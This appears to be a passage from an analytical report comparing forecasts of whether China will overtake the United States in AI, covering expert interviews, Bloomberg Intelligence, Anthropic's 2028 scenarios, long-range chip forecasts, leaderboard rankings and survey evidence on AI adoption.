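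Yao thought China could repeat its success in electric cars and other manufacturing. He argued that Chinese teams quickly copy a method once someone has shown that it works, and sometimes improve on it. He said China would first need to solve its problem with chipmaking machines, develop a market of businesses willing to pay for AI, and find more people willing to take risks on untested ideas.

Lin used electric cars to make nearly the opposite point. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he recalled that wealthy Americans kept investing in early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents. He believed wealthy Chinese would have preferred something safer. By this account, China did well in electric cars only after others had taken the early risks.

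The comparison with cars works only if the methods of AI stabilize. A carmaker that can build a familiar product more cheaply may eventually outsell the company that invented it. But if a new approach replaces the old one every year or two, a follower has to catch up again each time. Yao said that if a new approach emerged by 2027, OpenAI was the company most likely to lead it. His optimism therefore depends on the same assumption as Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 forecast, that good engineering will come to matter more than discovery.

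Yao also described how a company that is slightly behind could earn much less. Suppose an engineer has ten tasks a day, and the best model gets nine right while a weaker one gets five. Someone has to find and fix the five mistakes, so businesses will pay much more for the better model. He expected the gap between the best model and the rest to keep widening in the business market. If he is right, the leading American companies will earn far more than their Chinese rivals even when the lag is only a few months, and they can spend the money on compute.

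Tang was the least optimistic of the three. He said that excitement about Chinese open models might lead people to think China had overtaken the United States, but that the gap "might still be widening" because most American models are closed. He may have meant that outsiders underestimate what American companies have, though he gave no measurements. Zhipu had just raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so he had good reason to sound more confident than he did.

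All three spoke before Moonshot released Kimi K3, which narrowed the gap on several measures. They also spoke before the United States restricted chip rental and American companies made distillation harder. The first change makes a Chinese lead more likely and the other two make it less likely, so the forecasts aren't obviously too high or too low now.

### Does Bloomberg Intelligence expect China to lead?

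Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast seems to contradict itself. Its analysts, led by Francis Chan, expect China to rank first in eight of the 17 industries by 2030, and one of the eight is large language models. Yet they think American models will probably remain slightly ahead at the cutting edge. They expect the two countries to share technological leadership in AI, with neither gaining an overall advantage.

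The two statements are consistent if ranking first in language models means leading the industry. The analysts think China's skill at optimizing software positions it well to apply AI at low cost. A country could then supply more of the world's models without making the most capable ones. On this reading, Bloomberg Intelligence doesn't forecast a change of leader, because the best models would still be American.

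News outlets chose different parts of the forecast for their headlines. The Chinese site Phoenix (凤凰网) announced in *美媒最新研究报告称2030年中国将在8大关键产业领先全球* (2026) that China would lead the world in eight key industries and that its language models would race to first place. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul wrote in *SUA și China se apropie de paritate în domeniul inteligenței artificiale* that the two countries were approaching parity. Further down, both articles mentioned the slight American edge.

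The analysts also expect that by 2030 China will lead in electric cars, energy storage and the manufacture of biological drugs. It already leads in humanoid robots and parts of shipbuilding. They expect it only to become competitive in chips and optical networking equipment, where it is now behind, and they don't expect it to become fully self-sufficient in semiconductors. The chip forecasts are roughly compatible with Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei, if "competitive" doesn't mean equal in output.

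Three weeks earlier, Robert Lea, another analyst at the firm, had written that China's progress cast doubt on whether American supremacy in AI could last. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) shows that he based this on the 3% gap on a single set of tests, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. But DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, and 12 of the top 15 models were not Chinese.

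Lea also gave a reason to doubt a Chinese lead. He said China's AI industry might not make a profit until 2030, because more than 1,100 language models are competing in a price war. Companies that lose money on their models will find it harder to pay for the next training run, especially if they have no other business to cover the losses.

Recorded Future was more cautious in May 2025, predicting that Chinese models might outperform American ones at times or in particular fields, but that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030. Its analysts compared the two countries on funding, regulation, talent, adoption, model performance and compute, and found that China didn't clearly lead in any of them. Both predictions have held so far. China's Kimi K3 topped a ranking of web-page design in July 2026 but was months behind American models on broader tests.

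The analysts wrote in a footnote that they were assuming the United States could sustain its pace and existing advantages. If American companies slow down for safety or run short of electricity, the forecast no longer applies. The analysts also estimated that China was three to six months behind, based partly on Elo ratings, which tend to make the gap look small.

RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), published a month later, concluded that China would probably remain "at least a close second". That forecast would be correct whether China stayed behind for decades or took the lead.

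### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028, the year by which it expects AI to have begun transforming the economy. In one, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, blocked Chinese access to data centers abroad and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a leap like Mythos Preview in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

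In the other scenario, the United States leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China makes better use of them. Its army and security services adopt AI quickly, and Huawei and Alibaba run data centers across poorer countries, offering cheap models that are good enough. China can spare its own chips for export because American chips meet much of its demand at home.

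Anthropic doesn't say how likely either scenario is. Both are conditional forecasts, meant to show what follows from American policy, and the paper ends with a list of the policies Anthropic wants. Its introduction warns that without them China could end up "even overtaking America", but in the bad scenario China is still slightly behind. Most testers also measure a lag of a few months today, so Anthropic's bad outcome for models is close to the present situation.

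The better scenario would be a much bigger change. If China was seven months behind in May 2026, the lag would reach 12 months two years later if Chinese developers made only 19 months' worth of American progress in that time. It would reach 24 months if they made only seven months' worth.

Anthropic cites an estimate that with stricter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China. By the formula behind IFP's 13-month estimate, that advantage gives a lead of about 11 months if effective compute grows 13-fold a year, or 18 months if it grows fivefold. A 24-month lead would require growth of only 3.3-fold a year, which is slower than most estimates. The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if the controls work almost perfectly, but the upper end probably also requires automated research to widen the gap.

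The scenarios also leave out some combinations. The United States might tighten its controls, but Chinese laboratories might still stay close because they learn to do without American models. The United States might also leave the loopholes open and still pull ahead, because AI speeds up research most where there are the most chips. Anthropic would have had less reason to describe either case in a paper arguing for stricter controls.

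Warnings about China have helped many American companies. Transformer reports that the day after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". Samm Sacks, who researches Chinese technology policy, told the publication of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Anthropic's proposals would also protect its revenue.

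The forecast has become easier to test since May, because Washington has restricted chip rental and American companies have made distillation harder, as Anthropic wanted. If the restrictions hold and China is still only about six months behind in 2028, Anthropic will have overestimated their effect.

### After 2030

The *AI 2027* compute forecast gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States in both compute and models after 2030, because by then China might have mastered EUV lithography and American companies would be struggling to get enough electricity.

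Dan Wang used to hold a similar view. He describes China as an "engineering state", which is good at building things quickly, and the United States as a "lawyerly society", which protects inventions and private wealth. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States. It has 39 nuclear power plants under construction, while the United States has none. Wang writes that China would have almost every other advantage if it could solve its chip shortage.

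Wang has changed his mind over the past year, mainly because the gap in compute keeps widening. He thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. He believes that China's government holds its companies back by limiting imports of Nvidia's chips and by making entrepreneurs fear the treatment it gave Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. American companies earn more and attract many of China's best researchers. Wang puts the current American lead at six to nine months.

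Wang and the *AI 2027* forecaster agree that China's chances depend on chips but disagree about when China could make good ones. Even if China had a working EUV machine soon after 2030, its factories would need many more and would have to learn to use them at high yields, while TSMC would have had more than ten years' head start. Wang's estimate implies that Chinese chips will not be competitive before about 2036, the start of the 10-to-20-year period in which Li Cheng thinks China could end American dominance.

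These long-range forecasts also assume that the contest will still be undecided in the 2030s. If AI takes over most AI research before then, better Chinese chips may come too late to affect the outcome.

### How much would first place on a leaderboard matter?

A Chinese model could top a major ranking long before China takes a lasting lead. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* explains a prediction that a Chinese laboratory would top such a ranking by October 2026. The ranking has to be a broad one, such as the Arena or the Artificial Analysis index, so winning in a single subject doesn't count.

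State of AI based the prediction partly on DeepSeek's R1, which beat OpenAI's o1 by less than one percentage point on each of three tests. It argued that, with margins that thin, overtaking now depended on who released a model when. Kimi K3 later came third on the Artificial Analysis index and first on the Arena's coding board, but those rankings fell short of the standard.

The reasoning about release dates is sound, but it also applies to any model that takes the lead. American companies release new leading models so often that a Chinese model that went slightly ahead would probably stay there for only a few weeks. To keep the lead, its developer would have to release better models as often as the American companies do, with far less compute.

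State of AI argues that even a brief lead would matter, because companies, governments and journalists use rankings to decide who is ahead. It predicts that buyers would reconsider whether they need American models, and that American companies would respond with lower prices or faster releases.

Many Americans think China already leads. In late June 2026, before Kimi K3 came out, the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* survey found that 36% of American adults thought China was more advanced in developing AI, and only 12% thought the United States was. Another 18% considered them about equal, and 33% weren't sure. American companies had built every frontier model since 2023, so the 36% were wrong, at least about models, and public opinion is poor evidence of a Chinese lead.

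### Is China already ahead in using AI?

Some people think how widely a country uses AI matters more than whether it has the best models. Recorded Future's analysts expect the spread of AI, more than invention, to determine which country benefits most from it. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* argues that China's real strength is deploying new technology at scale, which it has practiced for decades by automating factories and digitizing infrastructure. The paper cites machine vision, autonomous vehicles, logistics and elder care as examples. In October 2026 Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and China specialist, said that China was many steps ahead in applying AI to the economy.

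The Chinese government's AI Plus plan, published in August 2025, calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a translation of a Foreign Policy article by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika. The article notes that nobody quite knows what these percentages measure. If they mean the share of working-age people who use AI, China would have to more than quadruple the level that Microsoft estimated in late 2025. If any phone with an AI assistant counts, China may already be close to the targets.

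Surveys don't show a clear Chinese lead. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Microsoft's estimate from November 2025 that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States. Because China's population is much larger, that meant about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. The share matters more for how productive each economy becomes than the number of users, which matters more to a company that wants customers or data.

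A McKinsey survey from March 2025 found that AI use was almost the same in Greater China (56% of respondents) and North America (57%). People sometimes read the survey as showing a Chinese lead at work, because 25% in Greater China used AI regularly for work, compared with 15% in North America. But those figures seem to cover only people who use AI just for work, because they add up to the totals when combined with the 31% in Greater China and 42% in North America who used it for both work and private purposes. Counting both groups, about the same share used AI for work in each region.

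China's lead is clearest among open-weight models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, and American developers for 15.8%, The Decoder reports. In September 2025, 63% of new models adapted from existing ones were based on Chinese models. On the OpenRouter marketplace, Chinese open models' share of use rose from 1.2% at the end of 2024 to 30% during 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI innovation*.

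The 30% is a share of use on OpenRouter, though the Atlantic Council describes it as a share of global AI use. Most people use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude directly, which OpenRouter doesn't record. Download counts also leave out the strongest American models, because nobody can download them. The figures show that developers who want an open model often choose a Chinese one, but not that the world uses Chinese AI more than American AI.

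A Foreign Affairs article from November 2026, which Minval translated into Russian, argues that the United States is well ahead in adoption. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as much as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. This matters because most small companies get AI through the software they already use, rather than by experimenting with models themselves.

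The article gives Chinese hospitals as an example. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, media reported that hospitals, state companies and local governments were rapidly adopting its models. But many had bought standalone machines with a preinstalled model and never connected them to their other systems. Small hospitals often couldn't connect them because they had no system for collecting the necessary data, and some still kept patients' records on paper. In the United States, 95% of doctors use electronic records, so hospitals can add AI that suggests treatments or handles bills.

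The article also argues that American universities and companies work together more closely, and that central planning can slow adoption. Officials who have to meet the AI Plus plan's targets may spend money on vague goals such as global cooperation instead of uses that already work, such as health care.

Some of this evidence is old. The ranking of countries by cloud use dates from 2022, and the figures on joint research by universities and companies cover 2015 to 2019. Most of it also measures what a country needs to adopt AI rather than adoption itself. Forecasters made a similar mistake about models when they counted China's papers and patents. But Microsoft's estimate of actual use supports the same conclusion, so the claim that China is far ahead in adoption looks wrong for office work and services. Factories may be different, because China has more experience with robots and automation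 there and the article's evidence hardly covers them.

China's lead in open models may also be less secure than it looks. Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues in July 2026 that the government was not pressing them to close their models, but news reports said Beijing was considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones. If Beijing imposed such limits, or if companies closed their best models to make money, developers abroad would have fewer reasons to build on Chinese AI.
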